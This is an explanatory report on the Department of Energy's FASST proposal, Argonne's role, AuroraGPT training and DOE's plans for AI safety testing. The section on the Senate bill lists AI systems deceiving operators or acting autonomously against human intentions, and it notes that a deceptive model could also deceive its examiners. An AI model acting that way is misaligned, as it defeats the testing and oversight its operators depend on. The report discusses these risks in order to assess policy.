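# Argonne National Laboratory and the Department of Energy's FASST proposal for AI

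## How Argonne and other laboratories came to propose a national AI program, 2019 to 2023

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST, was a proposal by the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build large AI models for science and national security at its national laboratories. DOE also wanted to fund AI safety research and a government capacity to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. It made the proposal public in 2024. A Senate bill to authorize FASST lapsed, and the Trump administration's Genesis Mission, a national program for AI in science that DOE runs, took FASST's place. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, never formally led FASST, but its computing chief, Rick Stevens, helped design it and presented the most detailed public plan for it. His ideas only partly matched DOE's official position.

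### DOE, Argonne and the Aurora supercomputer

Besides its energy work, DOE is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile and funds more physical science than any other federal agency. It has 17 national laboratories with over 70,000 staff, plus 34 "user facilities" (large instruments, such as X-ray sources, that outside scientists can apply to use) (Senator Joe Manchin, *Chairman Manchin's Opening Statement*, 2023).

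The laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia still work on warheads for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that handles nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley report instead to DOE's Office of Science. Argonne, which describes itself as the nation's first national laboratory, does basic and applied research. The supercomputers are divided the same way. Livermore's El Capitan is for classified stockpile work, while Argonne's Aurora belongs to the Office of Science, according to the Exascale Computing Project (2024), the DOE program that prepared software for the new machines.

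Aurora is an exascale computer, which means it can do at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024) reported that it ranked second in the world in May 2024, at 1.01 exaflops with 87% of the machine in use. It ranked first, at 10.6 exaflops, on a benchmark that allows less precise arithmetic. AI models can be trained with less precise arithmetic, so the 10.6 exaflops figure matters more here. Stevens later stated his computing targets in "AI exaflops", each a billion billion low-precision operations a second.

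### What training a foundation model involves

FASST was partly based on a 2023 laboratory report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, by Carter, Feddema and colleagues. FASST's central product was to be the foundation model, which the report defined in the standard way, as a model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to a wide range of tasks.

Its builders start by cutting the data into tokens, units such as a piece of a word or an encoded measurement. In the usual method, the model predicts the next token in a sequence. The training software compares that prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Because nobody has to label the data by hand, the software can repeat this step over trillions of tokens, for many weeks, on a very large computer.

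Stevens (2023) told senators in *Testimony of Rick Stevens* that the initial training of a model often takes months, that refining and evaluating it and improving its safety takes many more, and that making versions for specific purposes takes many more again. He said leading groups had about 1,000 people working on a handful of models. Laboratory scientists were used to writing a separate simulation code for each problem, but Stevens thought a single science model could serve hundreds or thousands of applications.

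### The workshops

The laboratories had a precedent for starting a program like this. In September 2019, Nichols, Stevens and Yelick, in *AI for Science Town Halls*, reminded DOE's computing advisers that town halls in 2007 had led to the department's exascale program, and said the new meetings were meant to find "the next big thing". A slide in *AI for Science*, by Stevens, Taylor and colleagues (2020), was headed "What's Next After Exascale". An uncharitable reading is that the laboratories had a big computing project coming to an end and wanted another. That wouldn't make the scientific case wrong, but the search for a successor began about three years before ChatGPT came out.

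Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley hosted four town halls between July and October 2019, with Stevens, Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley as co-chairs. The last was in Washington, where the three were scheduled to present AI "killer applications" after a panel of officials from DOE, the National Science Foundation and other agencies, according to the agenda in ORAU's *Artificial Intelligence for Science Town Hall Meeting*. A second series followed in 2022. Stevens later counted seven meetings in all, with over 1,300 participants from all 17 laboratories, more than 30 universities and dozens of companies.

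The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Final Draft of Report to the Committee* (2020), by a subcommittee of DOE's outside advisers, puts attendance at the four 2019 meetings alone at over 1,300 people, from over 90 universities, while the report by the meetings' co-chairs gives "more than 1,000". By either count, a large part of the field took part. The more consequential part of the advisers' draft was its first recommendation, a ten-year "AI for Science" initiative with funding on the scale of the exascale effort. A large, dedicated AI program had therefore been proposed in writing by September 2020.

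### From the 2020 report to the 2023 report

*AI for Science* (Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, 2020) describes the first town halls in 16 chapters, on subjects ranging from chemistry and fusion to software and hardware. It uses "AI" for a broad family of methods, including machine learning, statistics and automated control, for building models from data and using them alone or alongside simulations. Its summary discusses generative models as a way to propose new materials rather than as chatbots.

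Three years later, *AI for Science, Energy and Security* (Stevens, Carter and colleagues, 2023) contained a slide on which the laboratories' leaders listed what had changed. Their list included the release of language models such as ChatGPT, AI that had predicted the folded shapes of a billion proteins, AI that wrote computer programs, and the arrival of the first exascale machines.

This led Carter and colleagues to propose a different way of organizing DOE's AI work in the 2023 report. In 2019, they wrote, it had seemed that DOE would gain plenty by letting individual research groups take up AI as they saw fit. They now thought this would leave the department following others, and they asked for a set of focused campaigns, each with hundreds of people assembling data, training large models and evaluating them. NNSA had also joined the Office of Science in guiding the 2022 workshops, which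 brought weapons work into the plan. Risk became more prominent as well. ChatGPT reached 100 million users while they were compiling the report, and they cited a pressing need to understand the new abilities of such models and the dangers to society.

They sorted the uses of AI into six areas:

- **Surrogate models.** These are fast approximations that learn from the output of slow simulations. One surrogate for a fusion plasma code, trained partly on Argonne's Polaris computer, ran over 5,000 times faster than the original.
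- **Foundation models.** When a nuclear weapon component fails a check, staff spend person-months searching old design and test documents for the cause. A language model trained on weapons engineering could do much of the reading.
- **Property inference and inverse design.** A model predicts a molecule's melting point or toxicity from its composition. Run the problem backwards, and the task is to find a molecule that is liquid at room temperature, holds a lot of heat and isn't toxic.
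- **Control of complex engineered systems.** Switching a particle accelerator from one experiment to another can take hours of tuning by hand, which AI could do during operation.
- **Autonomous discovery.** AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The authors wanted this for new materials and medicines, and also for weapons design, where a major refurbishment program typically runs 3.5 years behind its first schedule.
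- **Programming.** AI adapts old scientific codes to new computers. Stevens put the laboratories' holdings at over 10 billion lines of code.

Some of these, including the fusion surrogate, were already working on a small scale, while others were still hopes. The timetable was also optimistic. It projected that by late 2023 Aurora and Oak Ridge's Frontier would provide nearly five times the computing capacity that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Aurora, did not complete Aurora's acceptance testing until December 2024.

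Six laboratories each supplied one member of the report's program committee: Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia. Stevens represented Argonne. Seven other Argonne researchers are listed as key contributors, the same number as from Berkeley, Livermore and Oak Ridge. Both named editors worked at Argonne, which also hosted the finished report on its website. *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* (Taylor, 2023) called Stevens "a lead author", which is roughly accurate. Argonne's publicity describes him as "leading a strategy" for the country, a larger role than the title page indicates, where he is last of six names in alphabetical order.

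### The Senate hearing of 7 September 2023

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, chaired by Manchin, held a hearing on the laboratories' findings that September. The witnesses included David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy, and Stevens, a University of Chicago computer science professor who testified as Argonne's associate laboratory director for computing, environment and life sciences. The other witnesses were Anna Puglisi, a Georgetown University specialist on Chinese technology policy, and Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers for DOE.

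The name FASST does not appear in Turk's written statement, *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (2023). At the hearing, months before the public launch, he told the senators that DOE had turned the laboratories' work into "a specific proposal for your consideration" and gave its full title, but he described very little of what was in it (Rev, *Senate Committee Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Competitiveness Transcript*, 2023).

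In *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role*, a statement to the committee from the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists, Kaushik (2023) described a multi-billion-dollar annual program across the Office of Science, NNSA and DOE's applied energy programs. The program would set up AI hubs, build both open and classified foundation models, and test models from elsewhere. Kaushik supported all of this but warned that a model trained on classified data could give an adversary a single point of attack for extracting secrets.

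Stevens called for an effort "on the scale of the Manhattan Project". He argued that advanced models take millions of dollars of computing time and large teams, which few institutions have. He outlined "a possible model" in which DOE would build a network of AI research clusters around its computers and experimental facilities. The laboratories would run the clusters as partnerships with universities and companies, and would draw on thousands of scientists already on staff. The aim was AI that goes beyond human reasoning in science and engineering, which he told the committee some might call "a super-intelligence for science". He wanted the program to include safety research and saw DOE as a neutral party that could assess other developers' models. He also favored using commercial AI where it fits, though he thought it would never learn enough from DOE's own data.

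Nearly all of this was in the conditional. Stevens gave no budget, no number of clusters and no sites.

Turk also cited the Manhattan Project, but mostly to explain how a civilian agency came to do both open and secret research. His main point was that AI was different. DOE was "not starting from zero", he wrote, because Congress had already paid for the computers, software and staff. He did not propose a network of clusters or an effort on a wartime scale, and he presented DOE's work as one part of a government-wide strategy, whereas Stevens told the senators that only DOE could do the job. The two agreed on much else, including the need for classified models, partnerships with industry, and ways of testing AI systems for danger. Kaushik's mention of hubs suggests that the department's draft may already have included something like Stevens's clusters, though Turk didn't commit to them in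 public.

Much of the questioning was about the dangers of AI. Manchin described a class exercise at MIT in which chatbots, within an hour, had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students with no scientific training and explained how to make them. He asked what the laboratories could do. Stevens answered that over 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China, too many for people to check by hand, so supercomputers and other AI systems would have to help. He also raised alignment, the problem of making models reliably act in line with human values, and said, "We don't know how to do it". Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023) also reported the remark. Puglisi was more cautious about the MIT exercise, pointing out that a lot of biology lies between having a genetic sequence and causing harm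 on a large scale.

### Why Manchin pointed to the Exascale Computing Project

Manchin wanted DOE to plan more deliberately for AI, and he cited the Exascale Computing Project as a precedent. His committee had authorized the project, which began in 2016. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ECP Leadership Team Recognized with Secretary of Energy’s Honor Award* (2025) describes it as a seven-year, $1.8 billion collaboration among six DOE laboratories. Manchin said that China had the fastest computers before the project, and that the United States regained the lead when Frontier passed the exascale mark in May 2022. He also argued that Congress should expand programs that work "rather than creating duplicative new programs at other agencies", an approach that favored DOE, which his committee oversees.

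Diachin, who directed the project, reported that it finished on time and under budget. She was assessing her own work, but against targets that outsiders helped to verify. One target required at least six of 11 chosen scientific applications to perform 50 times better than at the start, and nine did. The project also got the Office of Science and NNSA to work together, which any AI program along the lines of the 2023 report would need them to do.

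The Exascale Computing Project was a less helpful guide to what FASST would cost. Its $1.8 billion did not cover the purchase of Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan, which, according to the project, was part of a wider initiative that also included the project itself. Kaushik described FASST as costing several billion dollars a year, so it would spend more in its first year than the project did in all seven.

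Carter and colleagues openly acknowledged a deeper mismatch between exascale computing and AI. DOE had invented and led the methods of scientific simulation for 50 years, so exascale computing drew on its established strengths. In AI, private companies set the direction and had been hiring away the laboratories' talent. The exascale project also had a defined goal, a machine of a stated speed with software to match. Stevens's outline came closest to this with a target for hardware, a hundredfold gain in computing per watt over ten years. He offered no comparable measure for the scientific models themselves.

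## The 2024 plan to train scientific models at the laboratories

DOE launched FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington, where Turk asked the audience to imagine a science model "like ChatGPT for English — but it speaks physics and chemistry". Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said in Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* that the program would work on scientific and security problems that companies won't or can't invest in. She didn't expect it to produce a chatbot that gives travel recommendations. DOE had asked Congress for $455 million for AI in fiscal 2025. Kaushik called that a starting point and thought the work would need tens of billions of dollars over five years.

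### The roadmap and the request for comment

On 16 July DOE (2024) announced a roadmap for building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with universities and companies. The plan had four pillars: data, computing, models and applications. DOE would convert the output of its user facilities into a form that AI developers can train on. It would also build a new generation of energy-efficient AI supercomputers. The models pillar covered foundation models and research on making them safe. The applications included finding battery materials, running the electric grid and working toward fusion power.

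The announcement did not specify the number of models, the size of the computer or the budget. In September DOE published a request for information, which US agencies often use to gather outside advice before settling a program's details. DOE asked which data to tokenize first, how to allocate computer time for large training runs, whether to release scientific models openly, and how to work with companies. The department still described FASST as "proposed".

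Comments were due on 11 November. In December, citing "overwhelming public interest", DOE's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025, four weeks into the next administration.

Stevens had been less tentative. *The Decade Ahead* (2024), his abstract for a conference talk on 13 May, describes FASST as a "decadal" initiative that DOE "has created".

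### Stevens's sketch of a five-year program

Stevens presented his numbers to DOE's computing advisory committee on 29 May 2024. They were his own and not DOE policy. He called them a "sketch of a plan", according to the American Institute of Physics report *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024).

In his slides, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Stevens described 11 example foundation models. Ten would each cover a field or mission: biology, materials and chemistry, particle physics, environmental science, computing, manufacturing, clean energy, carbon management, the electric grid and nuclear security. The eleventh would learn from the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and coordinate the other ten.

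Stevens wanted 1,000 trillion tokens over five years to train the models. By his figures, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 had each used about 15 trillion. Accelerators, cosmology, fusion, manufacturing and reactors would each supply 100 trillion, together half the total. These round numbers look more like allocations than measurements of the laboratories' data, and Stevens put a question mark after the total. Mathematics would supply 42 trillion, nearly three times what Llama 3 used, so computers would presumably have to generate most of it. He expected only 100 trillion tokens in the first few years, and warned that slow data preparation would hold up the whole program.

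The program would also need about 2,000 more staff, with around 100 people developing and evaluating each model. He wanted 200 AI exaflops of computing power for training, at a few sites, and another 200 for inference (running the finished models for their users), at about ten sites.

His yearly targets ran from fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, to fiscal 2030:

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models | Applications | AI exaflops | Active users |
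|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Some of these targets don't match other figures Stevens gave. Elsewhere in the slides he set a target of 100 applications, and he told the committee that DOE would need capacity for "something like 200,000" researchers a day, ten times the number of users in his 2030 row. He tied the growth in hubs and computers to growth in the budget but gave no budget, saying only that the program would fit within the $32 billion a year that a Senate roadmap had proposed for all non-defense AI. The targets count what DOE would build and how many people would use it, so a program could meet all of them with models that weren't much good.

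### How much computing the plan needed

Stevens used the common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition each parameter needs when the model makes a prediction. The other four are needed to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

The example below applies his rule to round numbers and does not come from his slides. Take a model with a trillion parameters (he put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion) and train it on 15 trillion tokens, using a computer that sustains 10 exaflops:

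- 6 × 10^12 parameters × 1.5 × 10^13 tokens = 9 × 10^25 operations
- 9 × 10^25 operations ÷ 10^19 operations per second = 9 × 10^6 seconds, or about 104 days

Training the same model on 1,000 trillion tokens requires 6 × 10^27 operations, which would take the same computer 19 years. Dividing the tokens among a dozen models of that size would take just as long, because the total number of operations stays the same.

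Sustaining 10 exaflops is also harder than it sounds, because a computer's peak speed assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy. In a real training run, the units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so the sustained speed is lower. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) lists Aurora as having 10,624 nodes with six graphics processors (GPUs) each, and a peak of 458 trillion low-precision operations a second per GPU, which makes about 29 exaflops in total. The paper's weather model sustained about 10 exaflops on nearly the whole machine (Foreman, 2025, *AuroraGPT*), or roughly 36% of the peak of the GPUs it used. Argonne's language models have reached only 9% to 22% of peak, according to *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026).

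Stevens didn't specify whether his targets were peak or sustained speeds. If they were peak speeds, and training ran at 36% of peak, as the weather model did, the 20 exaflops planned for 2026 would provide about 7 sustained exaflops. Training each trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would then take nearly five months, and the three due that year would take about 14 months. The later targets are easier to defend. At the same efficiency, the 200 exaflops planned for 2028 would process all 1,000 trillion tokens in 2.6 years, and the 1,000 exaflops planned for 2030 would process them in a little over six months. These times exclude failed runs and experiments.

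So the plan depended on new machines. Stevens told the committee that building the models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, which other scientists were counting on. But the computing needed depends just as much on model size, which he left open. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about a day at 10 exaflops. If most of the dozen models were that small, DOE would need far less new hardware for training than he asked for.

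### AuroraGPT, the pilot project

Stevens used Argonne's own project, AuroraGPT, to show the committee how much organization a single model takes. The project had eight working groups: planning, data, model training, evaluation, post-training (teaching a trained model to follow instructions and behave acceptably), inference, distribution and communication. Argonne paid for it from internal research funds (Thakur 2025, *AuroraGPT*), so it was never part of FASST. But *AuroraGPT*, a project page from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), describes it as a pilot for the kind of general scientific model that FASST envisioned.

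The early ambitions were large. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described a trillion-parameter model already in training. The ALCF page gives a range of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. By August 2026 the main training runs stood as follows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 7.77 trillion | Complete |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | Complete |
| 20 billion | 605 billion | 13% of the way through |
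| 80 billion | Almost none | Failed within 14 steps |

The 80-billion-parameter runs produced invalid numbers almost immediately under several training methods. The 2-billion-parameter model is the most thoroughly trained of the four. By Stevens's rule, training it took about 9 × 10^22 operations, around a thousandth as many as in the trillion-parameter example.

Foreman reported that the 20-billion-parameter model was already scoring about 69% on ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science questions where guessing gets about 25%. It had passed the 2-billion-parameter models trained with the same software after training on far fewer tokens, which is a good sign for the method. It is still far from the general scientific assistant Argonne had in mind.

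The project taught its staff a lot about training on Aurora. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the prediction error fell normally while the ARC-Easy score stayed near chance for over 17,000 steps. The software had been rounding tiny adjustments to some parameters down to zero. Without a separate test of the model's knowledge, the team could have kept using computer time on a faulty model.

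The AuroraGPT team has not yet tested Stevens's main idea, that DOE's own data would make a better scientific model. The 2-billion-parameter model was trained entirely on public datasets from Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Thakur said that using laboratory data would require turning database records into written descriptions, because language models take text. Filling in a template produces thousands of near-identical passages, which a model tends to memorize, so the team has another language model write each description. The team instructs that model to stay close to the facts in the record and to consider why scientists collected the data, since a virologist and a geneticist may want different things from the same entry.

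AuroraGPT's *Publications* lists about 25 papers. Many of the project's most useful products are tools and tests. Thakur's examples include AdaParse, which picks a suitable method for extracting text from each scientific PDF, and LSHBloom, which finds duplicates among hundreds of millions of documents. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, has 80 problems divided into 338 smaller ones. These tools and tests would be useful to DOE whichever models it used.

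The list also includes AERIS, a weather model with up to 80 billion parameters, which is closer to what Fu described at the launch than the language models are. It was trained on four decades of global weather records. Foreman reported that it beat the main European ensemble forecast at medium range and was competitive with GenCast, a Google DeepMind model.

### Government models or commercial ones

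Stevens largely repeated the case for government models he had made to the Senate, that commercial AI would not learn enough from DOE's specialized data and that DOE could be a neutral party. He also told the advisory committee that companies alone would not meet the department's security needs and that the government would need expertise independent of any companies it regulated. "The private sector is not going to do the lifting for science," said Stevens, who had asked the companies. "They're interested in it; they can't afford to do it."

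He still wanted DOE to use commercial AI where it fit, and his slides included partnerships with cloud companies. He also wanted developers to start building applications straight away on open models, which anyone can download, and replace those with better models as they appeared.

The claim about affordability was the weakest part of his case. His own slides included MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs new materials, as an example of a scientific foundation model, and DOE had already worked with Microsoft on a battery material that uses 70% less lithium. Fu's claim that companies might choose not to invest in some of what DOE needs seems more accurate. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, largely agreed in its comment on the request for information, supporting scientific foundation models as something the market had "historically underdeveloped" (SIIA,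 2024).

The most detailed objection among the public comments came from Lockwood (2024), a former DOE laboratory employee who had moved to the AI infrastructure industry. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, he argued that DOE's experts were confusing two kinds of model. They talked about trillion-parameter systems, then cited successes by scientific models with a few billion parameters, some of which take only hours to train. He didn't name Stevens, but the description fits Stevens's slides, which go from GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters to specialized models of proteins and materials.

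Lockwood thought DOE should leave the giant models to industry. He estimated that training Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, would have taken Frontier at least three to six months with no other work running on it. The result might not be worth having, because a language model specialized in one field tends to perform worse than a larger general one. He proposed that DOE use companies' models to generate training data for small scientific models, then train the small models on its own computers.

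Lockwood worked for the industry he was recommending, though he disclosed this and said the views were his own. SIIA, whose members also had an interest, wrote that DOE could not reach FASST's planned scale without commercial computing. Other commenters wanted a larger public role. In *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024), the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge supported FASST as a way to build federal capacity and public AI infrastructure. Mozilla (2024) asked DOE to make open source a priority throughout.

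Events since then have mostly supported Lockwood's view of general models. In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine DOE laboratories spent a day testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on more than 2,800 problems. Thakur describes a Brookhaven researcher who used an OpenAI model to derive an equation for a previously unsolved problem in statistical physics, though the model made quite a few errors along the way. Company models have since gone much further in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). AuroraGPT's 20-billion-parameter model was still in training in August 2026.

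These results weaken the case for DOE to train its own general reasoning model from scratch, but they don't settle the argument about data. A mathematician can state a problem in full and check the answer by computer, without an X-ray source or a classified archive. A model that proves theorems may still be poor at interpreting accelerator measurements it has never seen, and DOE can't simply send weapons data to a company to test how well its model handles them. DOE might be able to bring the model to the data instead, since SIIA noted that some commercial clouds can already handle classified information. DOE would still have to prepare the data and test the results, which Stevens had wanted it to do anyway.

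In September 2025, Argonne's inference service offered about 30 models. Four were versions of AuroraGPT, and most of the rest came from companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. A broader service that the laboratory launched in May 2026 also offered both commercial and in-house models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). DOE had also moved toward sharing the work. In the *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), DOE's Office of Science asked industry and others how to set up partnerships to prepare the laboratories' data for AI.

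## Safety research and national-security testing in the proposal

DOE and Stevens both used words like "safe" and "trustworthy" for three kinds of work. The first was making DOE's own models reliable enough for scientists and weapons engineers to depend on. The second was research on the safety of AI in general, such as how to keep future systems from behaving harmfully. The third was testing other developers' models to see whether they could help someone build a weapon or attack the power grid. A laboratory can be good at one of these and have little to offer on the others. Argonne's published work is mostly on reliability.

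### What DOE expected to learn by building models

In its July 2024 roadmap, DOE argued that building large models would teach it to predict and manage emergent behavior, meaning abilities or habits that a large model develops without being trained to have them. If so, making DOE's models reliable would also advance safety research in general. The argument has some merit, because people who train a model know what data went into it and can examine copies saved at each stage, which outsiders can rarely do with a company's model. But the behavior that most worries safety researchers tends to appear in the most capable models. AuroraGPT's largest working model has 20 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of the figure Stevens gave for GPT-4, so Argonne may never see some of the problems it would want to study.

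Stevens listed his own goals for trustworthy AI in the backup slides of his May 2024 presentation. He wanted models to align with human values and operating constraints, obey the laws of physics and logic when required, and give reproducible results. They should also cope with noisy data, resist attempts to extract restricted information, comply with regulations and explain their reasoning. Aligning models with human values is much harder than some of the other goals, because a physicist can check whether a prediction conserves energy but nobody has a comparable check for values. Stevens had already told the Senate that alignment was an unsolved problem.

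Stevens's open questions were all about measurement. He asked how to compare the behavior of different models, assess what they know about a field, detect new abilities, and judge whether they can synthesize scientific knowledge. In his Senate testimony, he had also promised fundamental research on avoiding harmful behavior in future systems, but his yearly targets included nothing on safety or testing.

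### How Argonne evaluated models as research assistants

Argonne worked on the measurement questions in its AuroraGPT project. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), which Stevens co-wrote, described a method for evaluating language models as research assistants. The method combines four kinds of test, ranging from quick tests that need few resources to slow, realistic ones.

Multiple-choice questions are the quickest kind of test. The team used a Google model to write 4,425 of them from 885 review articles in astronomy, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 85%. For a second set, covering five sciences, 140 Argonne volunteers helped write and review questions. Cappello and colleagues put the acceptance rate at 25% and took this as a sign that good questions are hard to write. However, reviewers had looked at only 317 of the 980 questions by then, and they accepted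 254 of those, or 80%. More worryingly, reviewers of the same question agreed on whether to accept it only 61% of the time. One small Llama model scored 20% on the accepted questions, the score expected from guessing among five answers. The team concluded that the questions were hard, though flawed questions would also pull scores toward chance.

Open-response tests require a full answer or a working program. On SciCode, the best models of the time solved only 7.7% of the main problems. For another test, six specialists wrote questions about atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films, and seven graded GPT-4o's answers. The answers averaged 3.7 out of 5, but the graders found at least five cases of made-up information, and the answers to harder questions were worse.

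In the team's "lab-style experiments", an expert works through a real research problem with several models and grades each reply against what a human researcher would offer. The first three took about 20 hours and 100 prompts. One expert asked models to rediscover a recently published method of saving a model's state during training without slowing the training. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the central idea, while OpenAI's later o1-preview needed one, although Argonne had also given it science-oriented instructions. Perplexity Pro, which can search the web, got top marks for its literature search after finding the published paper.

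The last kind of test covers many users at once. On 1 November 2024, Argonne recorded 180 conversations in which its researchers brought their own problems to o1-preview. Afterwards, 59% said such models noticeably improved their productivity and 51% compared them to PhD students or postdocs, but only 21% thought the solutions notably novel. These were volunteers' impressions at the end of a session, and nobody timed the same work without the model for comparison.

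The team then used a Llama model to score 125 of the conversations on 29 scientific skills. It rated o1-preview strong on subject knowledge and weak on experimental design and causal reasoning. Cappello and colleagues called this a proof of concept and said people still had to check the results, because language models tend to grade too generously. That is a problem for Stevens's plan to test other developers' models, in which AI systems and large computers would do as much of the assessment as possible.

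One of their experiments tested something close to what Stevens meant by robustness. Chemists can write the same molecule in several ways, and the accuracy of OpenAI's models generally fell when the team rewrote the molecules in its questions. A scientist using these models could therefore get a different answer by changing only the notation.

*EAIRA* has much less on dangerous abilities. Argonne worked with Lawrence Livermore on ChemRisk, a set of questions about molecules that serves as a proxy for whether a model could help someone make explosives or toxic chemicals. In a preliminary run, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on molecular design and tied with it in the other two categories. Every score was a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each category had only a handful of questions, far too few to judge either model. The results are also hard to interpret because a good chemistry assistant should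 do well on most of the same questions. A model's knowledge of chemistry also doesn't show whether its safeguards would stop it from helping an attacker.

### The 2023 executive order and its revocation

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required DOE to test AI models for dangerous abilities. It was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to Stevens's slides, the order made DOE, through NNSA, the lead agency for reducing the risks that AI adds to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DOE had to develop testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out models, and tools to evaluate whether a model's outputs could threaten nuclear security, critical infrastructure or energy supplies, or pose biological or chemical dangers. It also had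 to develop guardrails against those risks.

In September 2024, the Department of Energy (2024) listed AI testbeds and an initial assessment of the risks to critical energy infrastructure among its work under the order.

The order also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. Training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would fall just below it. Stevens warned that better data and more efficient training methods were giving smaller models the abilities of larger ones. If he was right, a threshold based on the size of the training run would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, and the government would have to test what models can do.

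President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He didn't forbid the testing, and NNSA was still responsible for nonproliferation, but DOE lost the presidential instruction that had extended its role to biology, chemistry and infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a wider change in federal policy from AI safety (such as aligning models with human values) to AI security (such as protecting models from cyberattacks).

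### The AI risk program in the Senate bill

A law would have been harder to undo. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), the bill to authorize FASST, would have required DOE to run a program to evaluate and mitigate the safety and security risks of AI, in consultation with the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce and the intelligence agencies. It also called for research on alignment, which it defined as safety research that aims to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions". This differs in an important way from Stevens's goal of alignment with human values, because a model that helps a terrorist is also behaving in line with a human's intentions.

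DOE would have had to draw up a taxonomy of risks. As Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski introduced the bill in July 2024, the list had to include at least the ability of AI to:

- generate information at a given level of classification
- help generate nuclear weapons information
- help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy security
- help create malware and other serious cyber threats
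- undermine public trust in AI or in national security
- deceive a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise act against an operator's goals
- act on its own, with hardly any human involvement, against what people intended

Most of these risks involve people misusing AI, but deception and autonomous action by an AI system could cause harm without anyone intending it. An examiner can test a model's knowledge of chemistry by asking questions and marking the answers, but a model that deceives its operators might also deceive the examiner.

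The committee's version, reported that November, added vulnerability to data compromise by malicious cyber actors and vulnerability to any "other emerging or unforeseen risk" that the secretary of energy identified. The second addition would have let DOE extend the list of risks without going back to Congress. The committee also widened the taxonomy to cover datasets as well as AI systems.

Apart from the taxonomy, the bill left the risk program almost entirely to DOE. It didn't require companies to submit their models, set a deadline for testing them, or specify what should happen if a model did badly.

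The Senate bill counted a model as a foundation model only if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and was good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The 2023 order had used nearly the same words to identify models that needed monitoring. The bill would have directed DOE to build "best-in-class" foundation models. Read literally, this would have made DOE a developer of the systems its risk program was meant to evaluate.

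### Could DOE be a neutral party?

In his testimony, Stevens called DOE a "trusted neutral party" for assessing other developers' models. In the paragraph just before, he said he expected the national laboratories to be "a primary developer" of models for science and national security.

DOE has several advantages as a tester. It has no shareholders and loses no revenue if a bad result delays a product. Its weapons scientists can judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is correct, while most company employees aren't cleared to know. Staff who have trained large models will probably be better at finding faults in them. Stevens wanted DOE to develop methods of risk assessment and make them available to regulators, but he didn't ask for the power to approve or ban anything.

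A department that builds AI models has an interest in the results when it also tests them. Poor results for commercial models would strengthen the case for building and funding government models, and DOE would have a reason to soften the test if its own models did badly. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of DOE's predecessors, had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974.

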